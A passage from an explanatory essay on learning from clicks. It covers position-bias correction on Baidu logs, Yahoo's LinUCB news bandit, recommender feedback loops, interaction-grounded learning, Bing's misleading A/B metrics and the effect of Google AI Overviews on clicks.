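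*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that comparison. A random ordering of the documents the experts had rated scored about 6.69, better than any of the trained models. For one method, the original team had taken the propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's logs. Over 20% of the documents in the data were also placeholders, such as a box showing what other people had searched for.

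They removed the placeholders, trained a better language model to represent the text, and compared the methods on about 1.8 million sessions, holding back another 590,000 for tuning and testing. They estimated the effect of position in four ways, three using results that had appeared at several ranks and one using similar results at different ranks. The four estimates were broadly similar and showed that people strongly favoured the top of the page, so there was a position effect to correct.

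The comparison covered six corrections and three uncorrected counterparts. Besides propensity weighting and the two-tower model, it included regression EM, which estimates whether the person missed or rejected each unclicked result, and the dual learning algorithm, which learns propensities and relevance together and uses each to reweight the other. It also included pairwise debiasing, which gives clicked and unclicked results separate weights. The table shows the results with the new language model's representations. Click error is the average −ln *p* used to train click predictors. It requires click probabilities, which only the methods that score each result separately produce.

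| What the model learns from | Correction for position | Click error (lower is better) | DCG on expert labels (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each result separately | None | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Each result separately | Two-tower model | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| Each result separately | Regression EM | 0.215 | 7.66 |
| Each result separately | Propensity weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| All results on a page together | None | – | 7.84 |
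| All results on a page together | Propensity weighting | – | 7.89 |
| All results on a page together | Dual learning algorithm | – | 7.89 |
| Pairs of results | None | – | 8.23 |
| Pairs of results | Pairwise debiasing | – | 8.22 |
| Nothing (random order) | – | – | 6.69 |
| Nothing (BM25) | – | – | 9.54 |

The three corrected models that could predict clicks all did so better than the uncorrected model. Measured against the experts' labels, no correction raised or lowered the score by more than about 0.11, while learning from pairs of results instead of single ones added almost 0.7. BM25, a decades-old formula that scores a document by how well its words match the query, beat every model trained on clicks, including those that had the BM25 score among their inputs. Training on clicks had therefore led those models to rank results worse than the BM25 score alone would have.

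Hager and colleagues also applied the corrections while training the language model itself. The differences in score were larger, but the results were no more encouraging. The best of these models used no correction and scored 8.48. Its counterparts scored 7.80 with the dual learning algorithm and 7.45 with propensity weighting. The two-tower correction did raise a weaker model's score from 7.25 to 7.46.

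### Why the correction made so little difference

Models trained on clicks ranked documents worse than a word-matching formula did, and correcting for position did little to help them.

The first failure is probably due in large part to a mismatch between the training data and the test. The click logs contain almost nothing but the top ten results, which Baidu had already selected as good. The test set also includes documents ranked as low as about thousandth, and experts rated more than half of its documents 0. A model trained on clicks learns to choose among good results, but doing well on the test depends largely on rejecting bad ones, which matching words does fairly well.

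*Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) supports this. When the training data also included documents known to be irrelevant, models trained on clicks became better at both rejecting irrelevant documents and ordering the relevant ones. The researchers also trained models on relevance labels written by a large language model. These models did better on less common queries, while the click-trained models did better on common ones. For a common query, many pages match the words, and clicks help show which of them people find authoritative or well made. So the Baidu result doesn't mean that clicks are uninformative.

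The second failure is harder to explain. A lack of position bias can't be the reason, since all four estimates found plenty. Hager and colleagues also thought it unlikely that the model was unidentified, because the four estimates agreed. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. All four relied on results changing position in Baidu's logs, and the researchers acknowledge that Baidu probably didn't move them at random, so the estimates could share the same error.

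One such error would arise if Baidu's ranker used information that the new model lacks. Suppose Baidu puts pages at rank 1 partly because of a quality signal missing from the released data, and these pages are 50% more attractive than the model can estimate without it. The model would attribute the extra clicks to position. It would then estimate the propensity at rank 5 as 0.13 instead of 0.2 and count 10 clicks there as 75 instead of 50, so the correction would push lower results up too far.

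Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke tested this mechanism on a million simulated searches. When the model matched the simulated users' behaviour and could be identified from the data, it made no difference which ranker had collected the clicks. When they withheld 36 of the 136 features that the ranker had used, the estimates of position bias were wrong, and the error grew as the ranker varied its order less. Giving more weight to results in positions where they rarely appeared removed this additional error, but only if the ranker sometimes moved results. Even then, some error from the missing features remained. Because these were simulations, they show that this kind of confounding can spoil a correction, but not that it did so at Baidu.

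Zou and colleagues suspected that real searchers behave in more complicated ways than the examination model allows, such as by showing trust bias. They are probably right, but this may not be enough to explain the result, because the simple correction still helped in earlier simulations where the artificial users did too.

The remaining possibility is that the correction worked but the test could not detect it, because experts and searchers value different things. Zou and colleagues give medical queries as an example. Their general guidelines put timeliness ahead of authority, but someone looking up a symptom may care more that the page is correct. Experts also judge a query without knowing who typed it or what that person had already read.

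The improved click predictions do not show which explanation is right, because two models can divide the same clicks differently between position and attractiveness and still predict them equally well. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) makes the related point that modelling logged clicks does not by itself give a reliable estimate of how a new ranking would perform. Random swaps on Baidu's live pages, followed by a live comparison of the corrected and uncorrected rankings, would help a great deal, but only Baidu could run them. The scientific search engine had both, which may be why the correction succeeded there. Hager and colleagues also stress that their results concern one dataset from one search engine.

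### What a perfect correction would recover

With the right model, exact propensities and unlimited data, correcting for position would give *a*, the probability that a person who looks at the item clicks on it. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis note that researchers call this quantity relevance, attractiveness or preference. Attractiveness is the safest name, because the searcher has not yet read the page when deciding whether to click.

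The two news stories in the first section appeared in the same slot, so their propensities were equal and the correction would leave story A ahead, even though story B satisfied more readers. The examination model does not include satisfaction, so even perfect estimates of the propensities cannot recover it. If the result at rank 5 gets its clicks from a misleading title, dividing those clicks by 0.2 counts each disappointed visitor five times.

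## The Yahoo front page: every click a reward

The problem of position largely disappears when a service only has to choose what goes in one prominent slot. Yahoo's front page had such a slot in 2009, the Today Module, which featured one story with a large picture, a title and a short summary. The stories came from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) presents an algorithm to choose the story for each visitor. Its reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so it is a very clear example of a system built to maximize clicks.

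### The contextual bandit

The algorithm is a contextual bandit, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds has to keep playing to find out which pays best. Here the machines are stories, and the context is what the service knows about the visitor. Each visit goes through four steps.

1. The algorithm observes the visitor and the stories in the pool. Yahoo described each visitor by age, gender, location and past reading, in more than a thousand entries. The researchers condensed these into six numbers, five for how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers and one constant.
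2. It chooses a story.
3. It receives 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not.
4. It updates its estimates using that result.

The algorithm gets no feedback on the stories it did not choose. If it always shows the story with the best record so far, it may never discover a better one. If a new story has a true click-through rate of 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of its first 20 viewers click, and a system that always picks the current leader could then drop it for good. A bandit therefore has to use some visits to explore (try stories to learn about them) and the rest to exploit what it has learned.

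The simplest method, ε-greedy, shows a random story on a fixed share of visits, ε, and the story with the highest estimated click rate on the rest. The random picks waste visits on stories that hundreds of people have already ignored.

### LinUCB

Li and colleagues' algorithm, LinUCB, explores where its estimates are least certain. It gives each story *a* a score for the current visitor and shows the story with the highest:

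score(*a*) = θ(*a*)·*x* + α × √(*x*ᵀ *A*(*a*)⁻¹ *x*).

*x* is the list of numbers describing the visitor, and θ(*a*) is a list of weights learned from the story's earlier impressions. The first term is the predicted click-through rate for this visitor. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, and α sets its size. The matrix *A*(*a*) starts as the identity matrix and grows with every visitor shown the story, so the bonus shrinks as more similar visitors see it. The weights are θ(*a*) = *A*(*a*)⁻¹*b*(*a*), where *b*(*a*) is the sum of the descriptions of the visitors who clicked. The score is the top of a range of plausible click-through rates, which is what "UCB" (upper confidence bound) refers to.

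The arithmetic is easier to follow if every visitor belongs to exactly one group of readers. If *n* people in the visitor's group have had the story on their page and *m* of them have clicked, the formula reduces to

score = *m*/(*n* + 1) + α/√(*n* + 1).

Take an established story and a new one, with invented figures and α = 0.5.

| | Established story | New story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impressions in this group | 399 | 24 |
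| Clicks | 32 | 1 |
| Predicted click-through rate | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| Bonus | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| Score | 0.105 | 0.140 |

The algorithm shows the new story, even though its predicted rate is half the established story's. If the visitor clicks, the new story's score rises to 0.175. If she doesn't, it falls to 0.137, which is still high enough for the algorithm to show the story on the next visit from this group. After 15 impressions in a row without a click, the algorithm would go back to showing the established story.

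### Replaying a random log

Testing a new bandit on an old log is difficult because the log only records reactions to stories the old system chose. Li and colleagues used a method called replay. For a random sample of visits, Yahoo picked the featured story at random from the pool. The researchers then ran the new algorithm on the log of these visits, one at a time. If it chose the story the visitor had seen, they counted the visit and let the algorithm learn from whether the visitor had clicked. Otherwise, they discarded the visit.

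Replay needs randomly served stories because otherwise the surviving visits may not represent all visitors. Suppose the old system showed a tennis story only to tennis fans, who make up a quarter of visitors and click on it 10% of the time. Everyone else would click on it 2% of the time. An algorithm that showed the story to everyone would get clicks on 4% of visits, but replay would give 10%, because every surviving visit would come from a fan. If the system instead picks the story at random from a pool of *K*, each visit survives with probability 1/*K*, whoever the visitor is. Li and colleagues proved that replay then gives the same results, on average, as a test on live visitors, if visits are independent and visitors' behaviour doesn't change over time.

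The main test used about 36 million visits from one week in May 2009. To protect Yahoo's business data, the researchers reported click-through rates as multiples of the rate from choosing stories at random. They also distinguished learning traffic, where the algorithm explores, from deployment traffic, where the service always shows the story with the highest current estimated click-through rate.

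| Algorithm | Uses information about the visitor | Deployment traffic | Learning traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε-greedy | No | 1.596 | 1.326 |
| UCB | No | 1.594 | 1.569 |
| ε-greedy | Yes | 1.769 | 1.309 |
| LinUCB | Yes | 1.795 | 1.647 |

In the paper's headline result, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks in deployment than an ε-greedy policy that had no information about visitors. Most of that gain came from personalization, since ε-greedy with the same visitor information as LinUCB gained 10.8%. The exploration bonus made a bigger difference in the learning traffic, where LinUCB got 26% more clicks than the personalized ε-greedy. A policy that always showed the story with the highest overall click-through rate, picked with hindsight, scored only 1.615, less than either personalized policy.

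These results come from replay, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) compared with live traffic in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. Over ten days in November 2009, replay closely reproduced the daily click-through rates of the system then running on the front page. The comparison was rougher for algorithms that kept learning, partly because Yahoo sometimes forced a story into the slot without logging it. For each of these algorithms, the researchers divided the replayed click-through rate by the live one each day. A line fitted to a personalized algorithm's ratios against a non-personalized one's had a slope of 1.11, where a perfect match would give 1. Replay therefore seems reliable for telling which algorithm is better, but the 12.5% figure is probably less exact than the size of the dataset suggests.

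### Unseen stories and popular ones

Li and colleagues say in their introduction that the goal is to satisfy users in the long run, but their algorithm maximizes clicks. It therefore gets the same reward when a reader regrets opening a story as when the reader enjoys it.

LinUCB can at least distinguish a story that people have ignored from one that nobody has seen. Both may have a predicted click rate near zero, but the unseen story has a much larger bonus. Many simpler recommenders cannot, because they work from a table of who clicked on what, where exposure bias makes unseen and disliked items look the same.

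Exposure bias often leads to popularity bias, the tendency of a recommender to favour already popular items more than users' tastes justify. Suppose two stories both have a click-through rate of 5%, but the site has shown one 900 times and the other 100 times. The first will have about 45 clicks and the second about 5. A system that ranks by number of clicks will put the first story far ahead and give it most of the next impressions, which widens the gap. Dividing clicks by impressions solves the problem in this example, but only if the service has recorded impressions, and it gives no rate for items that were never shown.

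### Systems that retrain on their own recommendations

Most recommenders retrain regularly on clicks that their earlier recommendations helped produce. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated many rounds of this retraining. Simulation suits this question because the researchers know how much each simulated user values each item, which no click log records.

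Each simulated world had 100 users, and ten new items arrived in every round. The model made these assumptions:

- Users' tastes never change, and each user gets a fixed value between 0 and 1, called utility, from each item. Some tastes are much more common than others.
- Before choosing an item, a user already knows about 98% of its utility on average.
- Every user picks exactly one item per round and never picks the same item twice.
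- The list mixes recommended items with new ones, and users favour the top of it. A user picks the item for which rank^(−0.8) × known utility is highest.

The last rule is quite strong, because a user will pick the tenth item over the first only if she expects to value it more than 6.3 times as much. The 98% means that the simulated world contains hardly any clickbait. Apart from the effect of rank, a choice is an almost perfect guide to satisfaction, so the simulation tests the loop but not the gap between interest and satisfaction.

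The researchers compared four kinds of recommender. One recommended popular items. Content filtering matched items' attributes to each user's tastes, social filtering used the choices of a user's friends, and matrix factorization inferred tastes from patterns in who had chosen what. They also included a random ordering and an ideal one based on true utility. In one version of the experiment, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds. In the other, they retrained in every round after the first ten, for 90 rounds.

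To measure how alike users became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person the system considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. If two users each picked 50 items and have 20 in common, the result is 20/80, or 0.25. People with similar tastes ought to overlap somewhat, so the researchers compared this figure with the same pair's overlap under ideal recommendations.

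With a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then drifted back. With repeated retraining, all four recommenders raised the overlap between users above the ideal, and it kept rising without a corresponding rise in utility. Randomly paired users also became more alike, most when the system recommended popular items and least when it used content filtering. Users who got less utility than under ideal recommendations tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most with their nearest neighbour's. The researchers suggest that people with minority tastes may suffer most.

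The simulation shows that a recommender can make users more alike than their tastes warrant, even when their choices are honest. It doesn't show that people would be better off with no recommender, because its benchmark is perfect recommendation. The size of the effect in practice is much less clear. Chaney and colleagues say their results held for other assumptions about rank, but real users can also leave, search for something else or change their tastes.

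Two more recent studies use real data but still simulate the loop. Using Amazon purchases, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that each shopper's purchases became more varied, while the range bought by all shoppers together narrowed as demand concentrated on a few popular products. Under some recommenders, shoppers' purchases also became more alike. By contrast, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that when the rate at which users adopt recommendations was held constant, each person's choices became less varied over time, for every recommender and dataset in the study. So even the direction of the effect on individuals seems to depend on how researchers set up the loop and what they compare.

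Neither study measured the loop in a live service. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* says this is difficult because of limited access to companies' data, short observation periods and poor reproducibility. Nikita Bier's account of ragebait on X describes such a loop in a live feed, but it comes from a single insider.

### How much exploration can repair

A defender of bandits could reply that much of this damage comes from failing to explore, which seems right as far as exposure is concerned. If a service sometimes picks at random, every item in the pool has a known chance of appearing, and the service can correct for uneven exposure by weighting clicks, much as propensity weighting does for position. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could both raise utility and make users less alike, even with repeated retraining. They also urge services to log which recommender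 was running when each click happened, so that researchers can later try to separate its influence from users' preferences.

On Yahoo's front page, however, choosing stories at random got about 44% fewer clicks than LinUCB in deployment. The pool held around 20 stories in November 2009, so replay could use about one random visit in 20. With a million videos, it would use one in a million, and most of the random videos would interest nobody. Li and colleagues acknowledge that choosing uniformly at random may be too much to ask where user satisfaction is at stake. A service can use gentler forms of randomness, but replay then discards even more of the data.

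Other problems would remain however much the system explored. It can only learn about stories in the pool, so its logs can't show how visitors would have reacted to the stories that Yahoo's editors left out. The reward would also still be clicks. Given the two stories in the first section, LinUCB would settle on story A, which gets more clicks but satisfies fewer readers, and a better exploration rule would only make it settle on A sooner. The algorithm also treats each visit separately, so if a series of disappointing stories makes someone visit less often, the reward doesn't include the lost visits.

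### Inferring the reward from several signals

In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) tried to replace the assumption that every click is worth a reward of 1. They cite a study of online news in which readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time, and another in which older users' click-through rate was more than three times that of younger users. If people use clicks so differently, a fixed reward will be wrong for some of them.

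Maghakian and colleagues build on *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), which introduced a setting where the system never observes the reward and has to infer it from feedback. In that version, all users expressed satisfaction in the same way. Maghakian and colleagues let each user react in their own way, but assume that this way of reacting stays the same from item to item. They also assume three hidden states: satisfied (1), indifferent (0) and dissatisfied (−1).

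The method works backwards from a reaction to the item that might have caused it. Suppose a service shows ten images equally often to a user who loves two of them and is indifferent to the other eight. Before she reacts, each image has a 10% chance of being the one she sees. If she does nothing, the probability rises to 12.5% for each of the eight. If she clicks, and she only clicks on what she loves, it rises to 50% for each of the two. A reaction counts as meaningful if it more than doubles the probability of the image she actually saw. Doing nothing never meets that threshold if she is indifferent to more than half of what she would see under random serving. A click from somebody who clicks on everything leaves the probability at 10%, so it counts as 0.

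A meaningful reaction could still express delight or disgust. To tell them apart, the method needs a signal that is definitely negative, such as a dislike button that satisfied users never press. A meaningful reaction gets a reward of 1 without that signal and −1/*q* with it, where *q* is the assumed share of dissatisfied reactions that include the signal. If *q* is a quarter, one dissatisfied reaction in four gets −4 and the other three get 1 each, for an average of −0.25. An ordinary contextual bandit then learns from these inferred rewards. The derivation also assumes that the system can infer the user's state perfectly from her reaction, which rules out accidental clicks.

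Maghakian and colleagues tried this on data from an image-recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. The first two rows below compare their method with the service's existing hand-designed reward, which is set to 1. The other two rows come from a different period and use a separate baseline.

| System | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inferred reward, three states | 1.067 | 1.029 | 1.072 |
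| Inferred reward, two states | 1.005 | 0.949 | 1.337 |
| Inferred reward, three states (second comparison) | 1.010 | 1.026 | 0.918 |
| Clicks as the reward (second comparison) | 0.979 | 0.959 | 1.311 |

The three-state method did about as well as the hand-designed reward, since none of its differences from 1 was statistically clear. This is useful because nobody had to choose weights for each signal. The two-state version, which only distinguished satisfied users from everyone else, could not separate strong approval from strong disapproval, and it raised dislikes by about a third. In the simulations of an earlier workshop paper, *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (2022), a two-state system alternated between pleasing users and annoying them. The three-state system learned to please them even though dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" only 20% of the time and otherwise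 skipped the item.

In the second comparison, the bandit with clicks as its reward drew 43% more dislikes than the three-state method and, surprisingly, about 3% fewer clicks. The paper says the baseline for these figures is the click-trained bandit itself, which can't be right, because that bandit's own figures would then all be 1. The comparison still holds as long as both methods were measured against the same baseline.

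Maghakian and colleagues also simulated news recommendation with data from the Facebook pages of five American news outlets. Rewarding comments, as Facebook had once done, increased dissatisfaction among the readers of three outlets, while the inferred reward worked about equally well for the readers of all five. The simulation is weaker evidence than the production data, because the researchers estimated readers' "true" satisfaction from Facebook reactions and then generated the simulated feedback from that estimate.

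*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) later gave the first proof that a personalized version of the method can approach the performance of the best available policy as interactions accumulate. It also notes that the problem can't be solved without some assumption about how feedback relates to the reward. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the proof to exchanges of several steps, though under its guarantee, halving the average shortfall from the best policy could take about 16 times as much data.

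For clicks, the doubtful assumption is that a user reacts to all items in the same way. A misleading headline gets clicks from people whom the story will disappoint, while a dull headline on an equally bad story does not, so the reaction depends on the item as well as on the reader's satisfaction. A click on the misleading headline could easily pass the test for a meaningful reaction, and it would then count as 1 unless the service recorded a dislike. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can depend on content, and hope that a limited form of this dependence will prove tractable. Their production test couldn't show how much the dependence matters, because the service recorded clicks, likes and dislikes but had no separate measure of whether users were satisfied.

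## Bing's ranking bug: worse results, more activity

Companies often judge a new ranking with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares what they do. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the company still has to choose which measure to judge by. A broken ranking at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once scored better than the working one on the measures closest to the company's main goals for search.

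*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in a Bing experiment that gave some users very poor search results. The number of distinct queries per user, which ignores immediate repeats, rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so the results looked very good by those standards.

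### Why bad results produced more activity

People made more queries because they had to search again when their first search failed. They also clicked on more advertisements, because the ads now looked better compared with the ordinary results. This resembles the quality bias that the Cornell researchers looked for among Google searchers. Revenue rose by 30% and queries by 10%, so revenue per query rose by about 18% (1.30/1.10), and the extra searches alone don't explain the extra revenue. Kohavi and colleagues compare the effect to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere.

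To see what the query count was hiding, they split it into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The invented figures below show how the total can rise while the service gets worse.

| | Good results | First month of bad results | Some months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
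| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Sessions per user | 10 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Queries per session | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Total queries | 2,000,000 | 2,280,000 | 1,728,000 |

In the first month, people come back slightly less often but need more queries each time, so total queries rise by 14%. With queries per session up by 20%, sessions per user could fall by up to a sixth before total queries dropped below their starting point. A two-week experiment would have ended long before the last column, when some users have left and the rest visit less.

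A worse page can also increase recorded clicks without changing users' behaviour. In another Microsoft experiment, added code slowed the page slightly whenever someone clicked on a result, and recorded clicks went up. A browser reports a click by sending a small request to the server, and Chrome, Firefox and Safari often cancelled that request as the next page loaded. Safari sometimes lost more than half of these requests. The delay gave more of them time to arrive.

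### Why Bing chose sessions per user

An A/B test can't use the number of users as its measure, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, since a fall may mean that people are finding answers faster or that they are giving up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing it only if people still complete their tasks. Bing made the remaining measure, sessions per user, a key part of its criterion for judging experiments, on the reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. This measure also doesn't rise when people enter extra queries in the same session, which is how the bug inflated the total number of queries.

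However, the measure has serious weaknesses. People's habits change slowly. After one 47-day experiment ended, the difference in sessions per user between the two groups took about three weeks to fade. After a bug that gave people a very bad experience (the paper doesn't say whether it was the ranking bug), the affected users had not fully recovered three months later. This suggests that people remember bad service, but it also means a later experiment on the same users can pick up the effects of an earlier one unless the company reshuffles users between the groups.

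Small changes are also hard to detect. Suppose the standard deviation of sessions per user equals the mean. An experiment then needs about 160,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% change, and about 16 million to detect a change of 0.1%. Running the experiment for longer hardly helps. The width of the confidence interval, as a percentage of the mean, is roughly proportional to

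(standard deviation / mean) / √(number of users).

At Bing, the confidence interval barely changed over 31 days. More users join an experiment as the days pass, which narrows the interval, but differences between users also grow relative to the mean, which widens it. The remedy is to put more users into the experiment each day, which leaves fewer for other experiments.

Sessions per user also measures satisfaction only through the decision to return. Someone whose browser opens Bing by default may keep using it despite poor results, and someone who likes Bing may still leave for a better competitor. These influences shouldn't favour either version in an A/B test because they affect both groups equally, but strong habits or a lack of alternatives could hide a real loss of quality. The 30-minute rule adds another error, because someone who gives up and tries again an hour later is counted as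 having two sessions. Kohavi and colleagues say they would rather count tasks per user but lack a good way to identify them.

### Satisfied without a click

The opposite mistake is to treat a satisfied user as a dissatisfied one. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather and reads the forecast on the results page has no reason to click. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, called this good abandonment, because the results page met the need without a click or another query. A ranker trained on clicks would record a zero for every result on the page. Sessions per user would at least not penalize the search if the person came back.

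The three researchers, who worked at Google, sampled queries from the company's 2008 logs after which the user did not click or search again within 24 hours. They judged from the wording of each query whether an ideal results page could have answered it.

| Abandoned queries that a results page might have answered | Mobile | PC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
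| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper limits, since they include doubtful cases and ignore what Google displayed. When the researchers checked the results pages, they judged that Google had clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of these mobile cases and 56% of the PC ones. In one of the other cases, the page could have answered a query about the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport but didn't.

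The query alone is an unreliable guide to what a user wants. While watching a basketball game, one of the researchers searched for "iupui", the initials of one of the teams, just to find out what the letters stood for. He found the answer on the results page, but the query looks like an attempt to reach a university's website.

Asking people is more direct. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) surveyed searchers afterwards and also asked them for their reasons at the moment they abandoned a search. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one case in five had nothing to do with satisfaction, so any division into good and bad abandonment would misclassify some searches. Surveys also interrupt people, so researchers have tried to infer the reason from behaviour. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) studied searches on phones, where search companies try especially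 hard to answer on the results page. A model that included people's touch gestures identified good abandonment with 75% accuracy, better than one that used only the query and the session.

### What AI-written answers do to clicks

Good abandonment became a much larger issue in 2024, when Google began putting AI Overviews above many of its results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an overview. People clicked a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% without.

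These figures can't show that the overviews caused the difference, because Google displays them more often for some queries, such as long ones and questions. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for the form of the query and for differences between people. But they collected the results pages in April, weeks after the searches, so some people may have seen a page that differed from the one collected. "Ending a session" meant leaving the browser for at least five seconds, which people might do because they had found an answer or because they had given up.

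*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides the best causal evidence. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for up to two weeks. For a randomly chosen 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest went to Google's conversational AI Mode. So many people abandoned AI Mode that the researchers treat that group's results as exploratory. In the other two groups, over 95% noticed no change or were unsure.

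| | Google as usual | Overviews removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches that triggered an overview: clicks on ordinary results per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that triggered an overview: share with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Other searches: clicks on ordinary results per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other searches: share with no such click | 50% | 47% |

The last two rows are a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The small differences there could be due to chance. Where Google would have displayed an overview, showing it reduced clicks by about 38%. Agarwal and Sen later reported revised figures of a 39.8% drop in clicks and a 34.5% rise in searches without a click. Overviews appeared for about 42% of queries, so clicks across all searches fell by roughly 16%.

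More than half of these searches ended without a click even when the extension hid the overview. If overviews never prompt clicks that wouldn't otherwise have happened, about three-quarters of the no-click searches on pages with overviews (54 out of 72) would have ended without a click anyway. So publishers can't count every search without a click as a visit lost to the AI answer.

Position mattered here too, as the drop came almost entirely from searches with the overview at the top of the page, where clicks per search were 0.32 with the overview and 0.60 without it. Overviews lower down made no difference to clicks. However, Google had chosen the positions, so the queries with an overview at the top may also have been easier to answer in a few sentences.

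Removing the overviews did not change people's reported satisfaction with their searches or how easily they felt they found information. This is evidence against treating all the missing clicks as failures, but it is not evidence that the overviews made searching better. A general survey after two weeks could easily miss small benefits, such as a few seconds saved per search. Both groups also searched about equally often, and search frequency is the study's closest match to Bing's preferred measure. But with fewer than 400 people per group, and assuming the same variation as before, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 20% or more.

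The participants were also fairly active users of Chrome on desktop computers, recruited through a site for paid research. The effect may differ by website. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) examines Wikipedia's traffic after Google introduced overviews and contrasts its findings with research that found more engagement on Reddit.

### Inferring satisfaction with an AI answer

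If clicks are missing, other behaviour might show whether the answer was good. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to infer satisfaction with AI overviews from how long people viewed them, which results they viewed or clicked on, and how they reworded their queries. They used 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine, where users had rated the overview from 1 to 5, and 554 from a laboratory study of 31 people.

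AI overviews make the usual signals ambiguous. In ordinary search, researchers treat a visit of more than 30 seconds as a sign that the page was useful. After an AI overview, a long visit might mean that the overview failed to answer the question, or that it answered so well that the reader wanted to learn more.

Wang and colleagues therefore gave a language model the query, the overview, the user's actions and the text of the results involved. The model first labels each action as a sign of satisfaction, of dissatisfaction or of neither, and then predicts the rating. For the commercial data, they trained the model by rewarding it for predicting accurately and for labelling the important actions as a larger language model did. The table shows the correlation between several methods' predictions and people's own ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

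| Method | Commercial searches | Laboratory searches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule using clicks and reworded queries | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Fixed rule using time spent | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Language model reading only the query and overview | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Decision trees using behaviour and a quality score | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Interpreting actions in context clearly helped, but the predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the ratings, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. On the commercial data, the predictions were off by an average of 1.08 points on the five-point scale. The simple rule using clicks and reworded queries did worse than a model that used no data about the user's behaviour.

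In one case, a user searched for "Conference poster layout", viewed the overview for 42.6 seconds and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". A version of the model trained without the reward for labelling interpreted the second query as a sign that the overview had not addressed what the user wanted. The full version inferred that the user had adopted the suggested layout and moved on, but had found the answer too long. The user had actually complained that the overview was too verbose.

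The ratings came from people who chose to answer a pop-up questionnaire and who may not be typical. The researchers also had no human labels for what individual actions meant. They suggest using the predicted ratings as a reward for training AI overviews, but that would turn a rather weak estimate of satisfaction into a new proxy to maximize. Asking users more often, as some social feeds do, would at least provide regular reports to check the estimate against.

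### The dispute over the missing clicks

Publishers see the fall in clicks as lost income, whether or not the searcher was satisfied. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that well over half of the pages cited in overviews carry display ads. A page earns nothing from those ads if nobody opens it, while Google's own ads still appear next to the overview. Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on sponsored results, though they measured these less precisely than clicks on ordinary ones.

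Google has claimed that overviews send websites higher-quality clicks. This could be true even if sites get fewer clicks, as long as overviews mainly remove visits from people who would have glanced at the page and left. The remaining visitors should then stay longer on average. But in Agarwal and Sen's revised analysis, visitors spent about as long on the sites and left quickly about as often with or without overviews. This counts against Google's claim, although both measures are only proxies for the value of a visit.

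Some of the figures in the debate reflect more than the effect of AI answers. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a publicly available website, but this includes searches that would have ended without a click anyway. It also reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. That period began two years before Google introduced AI Overviews, so something else must have caused part of the fall.

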